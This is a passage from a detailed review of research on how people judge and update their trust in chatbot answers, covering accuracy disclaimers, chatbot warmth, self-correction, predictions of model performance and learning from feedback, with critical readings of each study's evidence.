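A general notice that a chatbot can make mistakes is true of any chatbot whose error rate is above zero, so it gives a user who expects 90% accuracy no reason to move to 80% or 95%. Most people also already know that chatbots make errors. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 US adults, conducted for Google and the Ad Council Research Institute, in which 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes and only 2% said it never does.

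Respondents also highlighted the parts of sample notices that they found helpful or unhelpful. Helpful marks outnumbered unhelpful ones by about 1.5 to 1 for "AI can make mistakes" and by 4 to 1 for "Verify the results". These ratios measure what people like, and a popular notice may still have no effect. Respondents' requests for more information are more useful. One wanted to know "how frequently AI is wrong", and another asked which categories were more reliable, but the standard notice includes neither piece of information.

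Trials of general warnings have mostly found little effect. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) randomly assigned medical students to see the standard warning or no warning while using ChatGPT to work out diagnoses. According to Blanchard and colleagues, the warning did not change how much the students followed ChatGPT's advice. *Always Check Important Information!* reports three experiments in which the type of disclaimer did not affect how people perceived AI-written science texts.

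A trial by Bo, Wan and Anderson had a different result. They gave 400 people AI advice on logic questions from a law-school admission test and on estimating quantities in pictures. Some saw a persistent disclaimer about relying on the advice, others saw the words the model was least sure of highlighted, and others got advice that implied an answer without stating it. Each reduced reliance on wrong advice in at least some versions of the task. But they generally didn't make people better at accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice, and highlighting also led people to reject more correct answers. People seem to have believed the advice less whether or not it was right.

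The two trials may not conflict. Medical students have some training in judging diagnoses and may already be as cautious as the warning would make them. The online participants faced unfamiliar puzzles, and their disclaimer was about relying on the advice, which is a more direct instruction than a reminder that errors happen.

Lower trust in AI may not protect people from a particular error. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Spearing and colleagues in which a message discrediting AI as a source reduced people's general trust in it, but the AI-generated misinformation they then read influenced them about as much as before. The message would have seemed effective if the experiment had measured only trust.

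More specific information seems to do better. In work by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, also in the review, people who read descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail caught more of its errors in three kinds of task. Designers should want this effect, and it makes sense that a cue needs to give some information about which answers are doubtful to produce it.

### Can a disclaimer make people overconfident?

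*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) argues that disclaimers can backfire because people take them as a sign of honesty. In the study, 52 people gave 378 sets of ratings to short passages about finance, medicine and AI. Each passage had either no disclaimer or one that appeared as small text at the end, bold text at the end or a banner at the top. Average trust was 3.94 out of 5.

The data don't support the claim that disclaimers cause overconfidence. That would require trust to be higher with a disclaimer than without one, and higher than the passages' accuracy justified. Todkar breaks trust down by topic and by whether the passage used persuasive language, but not by disclaimer, and has no answer key to show how accurate the passages were. The evidence offered for the claim is written comments, such as one from a respondent who said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits.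 Some people may well react that way, but comments can't establish the average effect.

Participants also rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them. The average was 3.40 for bold text and 3.12 for passages with no disclaimer, and the differences between placements were not statistically significant. Because people reported moderate influence from a warning that wasn't there, the question probably measures their willingness to say that warnings affect them.

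Todkar's participants trusted the medical passages most (4.15), while people in the much larger label experiment gave medical answers the lowest accuracy ratings. This is probably because Todkar's passages gave general health information with no specific advice, while the label experiment covered the dose of a prescription drug. Todkar's participants were also mostly highly educated, and 52 people are too few to say much about the public. Neither result shows how a medical disclaimer would affect people who ask about their own symptoms.

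### Whether people notice, and keep noticing

A notice can't work on people who don't see it, and whether people see it also matters to the legal test for an adequate disclosure. Asking people whether they saw a notice is a weak check. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 97.8% of people who saw a label identifying the chatbot as AI said afterward that they remembered one, but so did 29.5% of the control group, who had seen no label.

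A simple correction for false memories gives (0.978 − 0.295) / (1 − 0.295), or about 97%, so nearly everyone in the first group probably noticed the label. However, that label appeared before the chat began, in a study that paid its participants. Small print under every reply is much easier to miss, and without a control group a researcher could mistake a 30% recall rate for evidence that people had read it.

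People can respond less to a warning the more often they see it. This is called habituation, and it is a familiar problem with computer-security warnings. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a field test of risk warnings inside chatbot conversations, cites earlier evidence that people pay less attention to repeated warnings and follow them less often. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites a 2016 paper by Anderson, Vance and colleagues on why the brain habituates. People may habituate faster to the notice under a chatbot's reply because, unlike a security warning, it doesn't interrupt what they are doing.

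Nobody appears to have properly tested whether people learn to ignore accuracy notices they see repeatedly. Todkar suggests that people had learned to ignore banners, because banners on the AI passages scored 3.11 for influence, compared with 3.12 for no disclaimer. A difference of 0.01 isn't evidence of that, and the study didn't vary how often people saw a warning. *Safety Nudges* compares different weeks, but cautions that people may have used the chatbot for different tasks or become more aware of what the study was about. It calls for longer trials.

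A better test would show the notice to one group on every answer for a month, never show it to another, and plant similar errors in the first and last weeks. If the notice's effect fades, the groups should differ less in how many errors they accept in the last week than in the first. The researcher would also need to ask participants for their confidence as a percentage, since some may stop reading the notice because they already believe it.

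### Warmth and the decision to check

A chatbot's friendliness doesn't indicate whether its answers are accurate, so it shouldn't affect whether people believe them. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that answered three correctly and three incorrectly. Half the participants got a neutral chatbot. The other half got the same answers, but with "Amazing question!" at the start and emojis and emotional language added. Participants could look things up anywhere, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

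The researchers report that warmth significantly increased agreement only with wrong answers, but the estimates for wrong and right answers are almost identical, so warmth may raise agreement with both. For someone with a 50% chance of agreeing with the neutral chatbot, warmth raised the chance to about 67% when the answer was wrong (p = 0.030) and 66% when it was right (p = 0.057, just missing the usual threshold for statistical significance). With all answers combined, the effect was smaller and also missed the threshold (p = 0.077).

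The study measured agreement rather than belief, since it didn't ask people how likely the chatbot was to be right. When the chatbot was wrong, people using the warm version weren't significantly less accurate than those using the neutral one, perhaps because many who rejected the neutral chatbot's answer picked another wrong option.

Other work on manner is mixed. Blanchard and colleagues list a quiz experiment by Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, titled *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, which points the other way. Politeness differs from emojis and enthusiasm, though, and a polite chatbot may simply sound less sure of itself. The appeal of a friendly manner may also fade. In a month-long study, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), people at first found a relationship-seeking AI more engaging, but this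 effect declined with exposure, while their ratings of its helpfulness stayed stable. The engagement and helpfulness ratings did not measure beliefs about accuracy.

Warmth had no detectable effect on checking, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a sizable one. Participants varied widely in how often they checked. Of the 199 participants, 82 consulted a website other than an AI tool on all six questions, and 63 never did. Whether the chatbot was right also had no detectable effect on checking. People seem to have existing checking habits, which would help explain why a small cue on one answer rarely changes whether they check.

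Participants with more trust in chatbots were much less likely to visit those websites. But *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), a survey of about 150 people, found almost no correlation between trust and checking (r = 0.01, with a plausible range from −0.15 to 0.17). Survey respondents reported their general habits, while Yazan and colleagues recorded what participants did. Yazan and colleagues also measured trust at the end of the experiment, after participants had used a chatbot that was wrong half the time. Low trust may have led participants to check, but checking may also have lowered their trust, because those who checked would have caught more of the chatbot's errors.

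More checking didn't reliably produce better answers, either. The number of ordinary web pages people visited had no detectable relationship with accuracy, while people who tended to consult other AI tools answered more accurately. The researchers had chosen questions on which online sources conflict, so ordinary searches may work better on other questions. Still, the number of checks is a poor measure of success. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 11% of those who described their checking habits said they checked when something looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew, a habit that won't catch errors that look right.

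### Chatbots that correct themselves

A correction is a cue that comes after the answer. Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, recruited 120 people to chat with "Drew", a social chatbot that made small talk and then gave them a false health claim. Drew might say that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron, or that people who can't fall asleep should stay in bed. After more small talk, the correction came from Drew, from an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry or from a web page. The reported tests imply that the analysis covered 102 people. All ratings were on seven-point scales:

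| Source of the correction | Fall in belief in the false claim | Trust in Drew afterward | Drew's perceived expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr. Kerry | 3.00 | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| Web page | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.78 |

All the corrections worked about equally well on the false claim, but people thought better of Drew when it corrected itself. Participants also rated a true claim, which could have shown whether a correction makes people doubt correct answers too, but the main results don't include that comparison.

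Sen and Lee measured trust only once, at the end, and had no group in which Drew made no error. They therefore can't establish their conclusion that self-correction preserved Drew's credibility and the other corrections damaged it. Trust could have fallen in all three groups, or self-correction could have raised it above where it started.

It is also unclear whether the extra trust was a mistake. All the participants had seen Drew make one error, so they had the same evidence about how often its first answers were wrong. But a chatbot that corrects some of its own errors leaves its users with fewer. If it gets 20 answers in 100 wrong and later corrects half of them, 10 errors remain. A user who knew how often it missed an error would be right to expect more from it. The participants could not estimate that rate, because they saw only one correction, which the researchers had arranged in advance.

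## How people predict new answers from the ones they have seen

Warnings, labels and corrections concern an answer the user already has. But people often have to decide what to ask a chatbot before they can see how well it answers. A shop owner who has watched one write three good emails may have to judge from those emails alone whether to ask it about sales tax.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, called the rule behind such guesses the human generalization function. They estimated it from a survey and compared the estimates with what real models got right. They write it as

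$$b(x \mid x', f)$$

Here f is the model, x' is a question the person has seen the model answer, and x is a new question. The value of b is the person's belief, from 0 to 1, that the model will answer x correctly, given its answer to x'. Before seeing that answer, the person's belief is b(x | f), so the effect of seeing it is

$$\Delta(x \mid x', f) = b(x \mid x', f) - b(x \mid f)$$

If the shop owner gives the chatbot a 60% chance of getting the sales tax question right, and 70% after seeing it get a payroll question right, Δ is 0.10. If she thinks emails have nothing to do with tax, Δ for the emails is zero.

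Part of this idea appeared earlier in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), which found that people expected an AI agent's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

### Collecting the judgments

Vafa and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and gave each of them 15 pairs of questions. For each pair, the person estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how a model had answered the other, and revised the estimate. The survey didn't name any model. The 16,347 questions came from 79 tasks: 57 subjects in MMLU and 22 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles meant to be difficult for language models.

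In a pilot with randomly chosen pairs, people usually didn't change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and drew most of the next batch from the pairs it ranked highest. As a result, the dataset contains far more changes of mind than a random set of pairs would. After seven rounds they had 18,480 judgments. They then added a test set of 492 pairs, each judged by at least eight people, for a total of 18,972 examples.

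People were more likely to change their estimates after seeing a wrong answer than a right one. Across 10,000 random pairs, BERT predicted an average chance of change of 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. A wrong answer in chemistry affected predictions about metabolism, while a right answer about a TV sitcom had little effect on predictions about arithmetic. Difficulty seemed to matter too. People were unlikely to revise their view of the model's ability in chemistry if it answered a basic question about color correctly, but more likely to if it got that question wrong. One respondent explained a change by writing, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question."

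These inferences are fairly predictable. Given one question pair that changed people's minds and one that didn't, BERT ranked them correctly 81% of the time (an AUC of 0.81). Predictions based only on whether the first answer was right scored 0.60, and adding whether both questions came from the same task raised that to 0.69. GPT-4 scored only 0.64, but it saw ten examples, while BERT had trained on all 18,480 judgments. That difference casts doubt on Vafa and colleagues' reading of GPT-4's score as a sign that larger models may lose some of the relevant information. Llama-2 13B, which is much larger than BERT and was also trained on the data, reached 0.79. All these scores measure how well a model predicts whether a belief changes, not by how much.

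### From hard calculus to simple arithmetic

Suppose a user sees someone solve a hard calculus problem and wonders whether the same person can do a simple sum. She knows roughly how people differ:

| | Share of people | Solve the calculus problem | Solve the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong at math | 10% | 60% | 99% |
| Everyone else | 90% | 1% | 80% |

Before seeing the calculus answer, she should expect a random person to get the sum right 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.80 = 82% of the time. After seeing it, the chance that this person is strong at math is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.009) = 87%, so her estimate for the sum should rise to 0.87 × 0.99 + 0.13 × 0.80, or about 97%.

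This reasoning is sound when applied to a person. But suppose she sees a chatbot solve the calculus problem and reasons the same way, when the chatbot gets 82% of simple sums right whether or not it can do calculus. She expects about 3 mistakes in 100 sums, and it makes 18. Vafa and colleagues found a similar real case. People who saw a right answer to an economics problem became more confident of a right answer to a string of additions and multiplications, but Llama-2 70B got the economics right and the arithmetic wrong.

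The best evidence that people reason this way comes from Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*. They gave 414 school math problems to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT got 82% right, and its accuracy was unrelated to how hard people found the problem. But the 911 participants who predicted its results gave it about a 90% chance on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest. Their average prediction was 80%, close to its actual score, so a poll of expected average accuracy would not have shown that people overestimated ChatGPT on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones.

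Participants also revised their predictions as the calculus example suggests. In the study's regression, one success on a problem that nearly everyone fails raised their belief by about 13 points more than one on a problem that nearly everyone solves. Failures on easy problems lowered it by about 5 points more than failures on hard ones. However, the problem they made predictions about was always hard, so the experiment didn't directly test the inference from hard calculus to an easy sum.

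People's predictions seem to be more accurate for other people than for language models. In a small comparison by Vafa and colleagues, using 585 pairs of chemistry and logic questions, high confidence that a person would answer correctly was more reliable than high confidence that a language model would.

Dreyfuss and Raux then tested the idea on Dewey, a working chatbot that answers parents' questions. They showed 905 current or expecting parents some of its useless answers. Half saw mistakes that a person might make, such as advice on where to install a car seat when the question was which brand to buy. The others saw equally useless answers that no person would give, such as a recommendation of baby food. The stranger mistakes lowered belief in Dewey's performance by 80% more. They also made parents less likely to choose a link to Dewey over a link to parenting articles (39% compared with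 49%) and to go on to use it (about 6 people compared with 15).

Dreyfuss and Raux consider this an overreaction, since most of Dewey's answers are very useful. But a parent who has never used Dewey doesn't know that. Chatbots that confuse car seats with baby food may well be worse on average than the others she might come across, and if so, she would be right to take the mistake seriously.

In an interview with Zaino (2025), published as *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms*, Raux suggested that developers could train models to avoid the mistakes that damage trust most. This would probably keep more users, but it would make their beliefs more accurate only if they could predict the remaining mistakes.

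### Why a more capable model can do worse

Vafa and colleagues imagine two models. Model 1 can do only arithmetic. Model 2 can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. Model 2 is better by any ordinary test, since it can answer everything Model 1 can and more.

A user realizes that Model 1 can do only arithmetic and gives it 100 arithmetic questions, all of which it gets right. She concludes that Model 2 can do any math and gives it 300 questions, 100 of each of three kinds. It gets 200 right and 100 wrong. If each right answer is worth $1 to her and each wrong one costs her 50 cents, Model 2 is worth $150 and Model 1 is worth $100. If a wrong answer costs $3, Model 2 loses her $100. Model 1 is the better choice whenever an error costs more than $1, even though she would do best with Model 2 if she knew where it failed.

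To see whether real models have this problem, the researchers compared eight of them with BERT's estimates of what people would believe. They scored each prediction with

$$\ell_\alpha = y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b)$$

where y is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it didn't, and α is the weight on wrong answers. A given α corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when her belief is at least α/(1 + α), so α = 1 means a threshold of 50% and α = 99 means 99%. The researchers then rescaled the totals so that a perfect score is 1. Three of the models did as follows:

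| Confidence the user requires | 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B (smallest) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 (most capable) | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of all eight at 50% and the worst at 99%. This is probably because it got the first question right more often, which made people more confident in its answer to the second, even when that answer was wrong.

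The reversal in these figures is very small. At the 99% threshold, nearly all the weight falls on wrong answers, so the score is roughly the average doubt people would have about them. People would give GPT-4's wrong answers about a 62% chance of being right and Alpaca's about 61%. Because of the rescaling, making fewer mistakes also barely improves GPT-4's score. So the result supports only the conclusion that people would be no better at doubting GPT-4's mistakes than a weaker model's, which is narrower than the paper's conclusion. Someone who switched from Alpaca to GPT-4 would probably still have been better off.

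### Do newer models still fail easy tasks?

A repeat of the survey with the models of 2026 doesn't seem to exist, but later studies cover parts of the question.

One question is whether strong models still make mistakes that people wouldn't expect. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. The prompts came in groups of four close variants, and the researchers also asked how often a model would get all four right four times in a row, for a total of 16 correct answers. The top five averaged 85.8% on this measure.

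If a model's errors were scattered at random, 97% accuracy would give 16 right answers in a row only about 61% of the time (0.97^16 ≈ 0.61). The actual figure is much higher, which means the errors cluster in certain groups of prompts. This should help users predict errors, because a model that miscounts the mugs in one picture will probably miscount them in a similar one. But 73% of the wrong answers involved reading images, so a failure there may be a poor guide to how the model handles an equally easy question in words. In the calculus example, counting mugs would now work better than the simple sum.

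These models are at least as reliable as people on such tasks. People who tried one prompt from each group got 90.8% right, below the best models' single-try score. Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one earlier model had failed, so the results exaggerate how often chatbots fail at easy things in general.

The other part is whether people still react more strongly to mistakes on easy tasks. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. The researchers arranged for one, three or five attempts to fail, on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn $0.50 if it drew the right diagram.

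More failures lowered the average bid, from $0.27 after one to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Bids did not differ significantly between failures on easy diagrams ($0.23) and failures on hard ones ($0.25, p = 0.161). If people bid their expected payoff, the average bids imply expected success rates of 54%, 48% and 42%, although people had just watched the tool succeed 90%, 70% or 50% of the time. But participants had to write their own prompts, so a low bid may also reflect doubts about their own skill or a wish to avoid the work.

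This doesn't necessarily contradict Dreyfuss and Raux, who asked for beliefs directly. The diagrams also appeared in order of difficulty, which made the pattern of failures easy to see. Anthis and colleagues suggest that what matters is how certain people are about where a tool works, and that failing as people expect only makes a tool quicker to learn. People know what a calculator can do, for example, even though it is nothing like a person. How quickly people learn such patterns from repeated results is a separate question, and ten attempts followed by a summary give people more help than ordinary use does.

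When there is no right answer, people also seem to predict a model's choices from their own. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted the choices GPT-4o would make on behalf of a user. Their average predictions were closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose.

### Learning how a system works

If users generalize badly because they picture a chatbot as a person, explaining how it works might help. Rismani and colleagues tested something close to this. They distinguish a functional mental model (knowing how to use a system) from a structural one (also knowing how it works). Two of every five suggestions in their cover-letter task contained a planted mistake, and the better-informed participants wrote letters with more errors.

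The structural group's letters had more errors, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. The researchers had predicted fewer errors and used a one-sided test, but the difference would still be significant in a two-sided test (p ≈ 0.025). The extra knowledge made no significant difference to how many suggestions participants requested, accepted or edited, and the groups' letters were equally relevant, clear and appropriate in tone.

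Rismani and colleagues suggest that understanding the system may have made people trust it too much. That is possible, but there are more ordinary explanations. Some people in the structural group may have been tired or inattentive, since their video ran for almost nine minutes and the other for four, and the group did worse on a basic question about whether the assistant used AI. Also, only 42% of the structural group were native English speakers, compared with 67% of the other group.

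The structural video also gave participants little help in finding mistakes. It explained that the assistant filters its suggestions and continues the user's last sentence, but even a participant who understood this perfectly would not know which suggestions were flawed. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail, like those in the work by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, give people information they can use.

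### Machines, tools and companions

How people see a chatbot also depends on how others present it. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, tested this in November 2024 with 470 US adults. Some watched a roughly five-minute video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, and the rest watched no video. All participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or remembering things.

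The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. It increased ratings for thinking (5.00 vs. 4.47) and for emotions and inner life (2.15 vs. 1.62), but not for bodily capacities such as feeling tired.

A belief about mental capacities is different from a belief about accuracy. Someone can think that a calculator is always right without thinking that it has thoughts. In this study, people who saw the companion video attributed the most mental capacities to language models, but they trusted the output less than those who saw the tool video (4.31 against 4.77 out of seven). These were trust ratings, though, and participants weren't asked how many answers in a hundred they expected to be right.

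In August 2025, nine months later, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and ten of the capacities. The companion video had much the same effect. Because these were different people, the result shows that the video still worked in 2025, but it doesn't show whether the effect on the first group lasted. Ratings of thinking abilities were lower overall than in 2024 (5.22 against 5.58), perhaps because people had become more familiar with the technology.

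This time participants also answered eight factual questions with help from a fictitious chatbot named Theta, which was wrong half the time. They gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time. The companion video changed what people thought a language model was, but the video made no significant difference to how often they agreed with Theta. Average agreement ranged from 74% in the tool group to 77% in the companion group.

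The machine video did affect how people judged replies that contradicted themselves, which made up half of Theta's replies. People who had watched the video agreed with 57% of these, compared with 62% across all groups. Chen and colleagues see this as a sign of healthy skepticism. However, the researchers had made half of these replies correct, so rejecting more of them wouldn't by itself have improved anyone's score. Outside the laboratory, a contradiction is probably a better clue that a reply is wrong.

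Dreyfuss and Raux found a larger effect on behavior when people had a chance to learn. Their 117 participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a math problem to a person or to an AI, and saw the result each time. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. Half the participants dealt with an AI that had a name and appeared to type its answers, and the other half with a "black box" described in neutral terms.

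At the end, participants chose who would handle ten more problems of each kind. The best choice was to give the AI only the hard ones, and 73% of the black-box group did so, compared with 55% of the others. In the humanlike group, 34% gave the AI everything, compared with 15% in the black-box group. The effect of that mistake was fairly small, lowering the expected score from 14.4 correct answers out of 20 to 13.2.

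The groups were small (about 20 people in one and 9 in the other gave the AI everything), and the name, the typing and the wording all changed together, so any one of them could explain the result. The result also doesn't establish that the humanlike AI made people expect more right answers, because the final choice recorded which worker they preferred, not the success rate they expected from either. Companies' marketing also frames chatbots, and finding out what users conclude from it would require asking them what success rate they expect.

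## How beliefs change when people find out whether answers were right

In most of the experiments described so far, people judged a chatbot's answers without learning which ones were right. Ground-truth feedback is finding out, after getting an answer, whether it was correct. A programmer gets this feedback when the code she copied runs or crashes, but someone who asks why the Roman Republic fell may never get it.

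Dreyfuss and Raux showed participants every result, and most learned which math problems to leave to the AI. Two 2026 studies looked more closely at how this learning works and what happens without it.

### Learning to correct an AI's confidence

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can learn to correct for an AI's overconfidence or underconfidence. They recruited 200 people online for 50 rounds of a simple task. In each round, a participant watched colored dots move for one second, saw which color an AI had picked as the most common and how confident it was, and judged whether the AI was right. The participant then found out whether that judgment was correct and earned a cent if it was.

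Looking at the dots didn't help, because the researchers had made the numbers equal. They also simulated the AI and made it right half the time. Participants could beat a coin toss only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its being right, and this differed between four groups:

| AI's confidence | Typical value when right | Typical value when wrong | Correct judgments, rounds 1–10 | Correct judgments, rounds 41–50 |
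|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People corrected for an AI's overconfidence and underconfidence about equally well. Those with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at the start but only 19% at the end, when they still accepted 92% of its right answers. These participants learned to tell right answers from wrong ones, whereas general warnings tend to lower belief in both.

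Reversed confidence was much harder to learn. In that group, 44% of participants got 60% or fewer of their last 20 judgments right, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups. The share who learned nothing may be closer to half, since someone who always guessed would still get more than 60% right about 13% of the time.

### How one error changes a belief

Li and Steyvers described the learning with a model that works in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has 2.2 and 10% has −2.2. If c is the AI's stated confidence and v is the accuracy the person perceives, then

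$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here b is baseline trust, which raises or lowers belief in every answer, and w is how much the AI's stated confidence affects the person's belief. With b = 0 and w = 1, she takes the AI's confidence at face value. With w = 0 she ignores it, and with a negative w she believes an answer less when the AI states more confidence in it.

After each round she compares what happened with what she expected. The prediction error, δ, is 1 − v if the AI was right and −v if it was wrong. She then updates both numbers:

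$$b_{\text{new}} = b + \alpha_b\,\delta \qquad w_{\text{new}} = w + \alpha_w\,\delta\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The learning rates, α, determine how much one result changes her beliefs. On average, participants started with b at about 0.60 and w at about 0.69. With these values, if the AI is 90% confident, the perceived log-odds that it is right are 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.20 = 2.12, or a probability of about 89%.

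Now the AI turns out to be wrong, so δ is −0.89. With an illustrative rate of 0.18 for both b and w, b falls to 0.60 − 0.18 × 0.89 = 0.44, and w falls to 0.69 − 0.18 × 0.89 × 2.20 = 0.34. The next time the AI is 90% confident, she gives it about a 76% chance of being right.

If the AI had been right instead, her belief would have risen by only about one point, to 90%, because she already expected a right answer. Her belief can therefore fall more after an error than it rises after a right answer, even if she has no special dislike of errors. After the error, she would need to see about five right answers in a row at the same confidence to return to 89%.

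The error also changes her belief in answers with other confidence levels:

| AI's stated confidence | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived accuracy before the error | 29% | 65% | 89% |
| After the error, both rates at 0.18 | 43% | 61% | 76% |
| After the error, average rates from the overconfident group | 25% | 55% | 82% |

If the two rates are equal, she becomes more willing to believe an answer the AI is unsure of, because she has concluded that its confidence doesn't mean much. The rates the researchers estimated for the overconfident group don't produce this odd result. In that group, an error mainly lowered baseline trust (a rate of 0.46) and barely changed w (0.05).

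By the last round, b had fallen to −1.9 in the overconfident group and w had risen to almost 3. With these values, a person thinks the AI is more likely right than wrong when its confidence is above about 66%. These participants had started with a cutoff of roughly 25%, and the best cutoff was about 73%.

In the model, the people who failed with reversed confidence began with a positive w, as everyone did, and finished with an average of 0.01. They seem to have learned that high confidence was no reason to believe the AI, but not that it was a reason to believe it less.

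The model's "perceived accuracy" is the chance that a participant chooses "correct" rather than "wrong", which isn't quite the same as a belief. Participants never gave a percentage. Someone who thinks an answer is 80% likely to be right should choose "correct" every time, so her perceived accuracy in the model would be close to 100%. Li and Steyvers show very well that people's judgments improved, but they can't show what number a participant would have given for the AI's reliability.

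### People who report a percentage move more slowly

Other researchers have asked for the percentage after every result and compared it with what probability theory recommends. The usual benchmark treats the starting belief as if it came from a certain number of earlier answers:

$$\text{new belief} = \frac{pS + c}{S + c + f}$$

In this formula, p is the starting belief, S is the number of observed answers that belief counts for, and c and f are the numbers of right and wrong answers seen since. If someone starts at 80% and S is 10, one wrong answer should lower her belief to 8/11, or about 73%.

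*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that people changed their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as the benchmark (0.52 of the step, across 3,430 updates). The person in the example would stop at about 76%. People also carried some of what they had learned on one task into the next.

Changing a belief slowly may be more reasonable than it looks. If her 80% belief had the weight of 20 earlier answers, one error should lower it to 16/21, which is also 76%. Results were similar when the study set this weight in other ways, but the weight is hard to know for someone whose belief rests on hundreds of answers over years of using chatbots.

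An average update of half the correct size can also come from two different habits. Everyone might move the slider half as far as they should each time, or people might move it the full distance half the time and otherwise leave it alone. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) reanalyzes trial-by-trial beliefs to separate this inertia from learning. The difference matters to a designer because a person who isn't updating may need a reminder that the last answer was wrong, while a cautious learner just needs more results.

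### What happens without feedback

Li and Steyvers' participants saw only a color and a number, but in ordinary use a chatbot can argue for its answer. Jones, Wong and colleagues ran four experiments with real conversations to test whether people would still notice a record of wrong answers (*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*).

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the adviser which answer to defend. In the first four conversations, it defended the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched.

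The first three experiments used US undergraduates and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The fourth used adults recruited online, with either GPT-5 or another participant as the adviser. This table shows how many people adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation:

| Experiment | People | After four right answers | After two right, two wrong | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: feedback | 123 | 95% | 80% | 61% |
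| 2: no feedback | 128 | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: feedback | 106 | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: no feedback | 97 | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4: GPT-5, feedback | 140 | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4: human adviser, feedback | 123 | 51% | 45% | not tested |

The percentages are much higher in the first two experiments because the last question was one the participant had been least sure about. In the third, it was the one the participant had been most confidently right about, with an average confidence of 95%.

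A bad record made people more resistant when they got feedback, but it made no detectable difference when they didn't. In the third experiment, the always-wrong model's 48% was higher than the helpful model's 38%, but a gap of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.35), so the finding is only that people couldn't tell the two models apart.

Even with feedback, the learning was incomplete. In the first experiment, 61% of people still adopted the model's next answer just after seeing it get four out of four questions wrong. Given how unsure they were, about 40% would have switched by chance.

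Feedback also made people more likely to accept a wrong answer from a usually reliable model, which the comparison of 67% and 21% doesn't show. In the third experiment, the adviser's last answer was always wrong, so 67% is the share of people who gave up a right answer after advice from a previously reliable model. Without feedback, only 38% did so. People had learned, correctly, that the model was usually right, and this made its one error more persuasive. A user who has checked a chatbot many times and found it accurate will have the same problem when it is wrong.

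This comparison also counts against Jones and colleagues' conclusion that trust in language models starts high and is lost rather than gained. Their conclusion fits the first two experiments, where the helpful model already persuaded 90% of people without feedback and had little room to improve. But in the third, where people had a good reason to resist, trust went up as well as down: feedback raised the helpful model's success by 29 points and lowered the always-wrong model's by 27.

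The pattern was similar without conversation. Another 217 people in the third experiment saw only a one-line message with the adviser's answer, and far fewer of them adopted it. With feedback, 25% adopted it when the adviser's record was good and 6% when it was bad. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%.

### Comparison with human advisers

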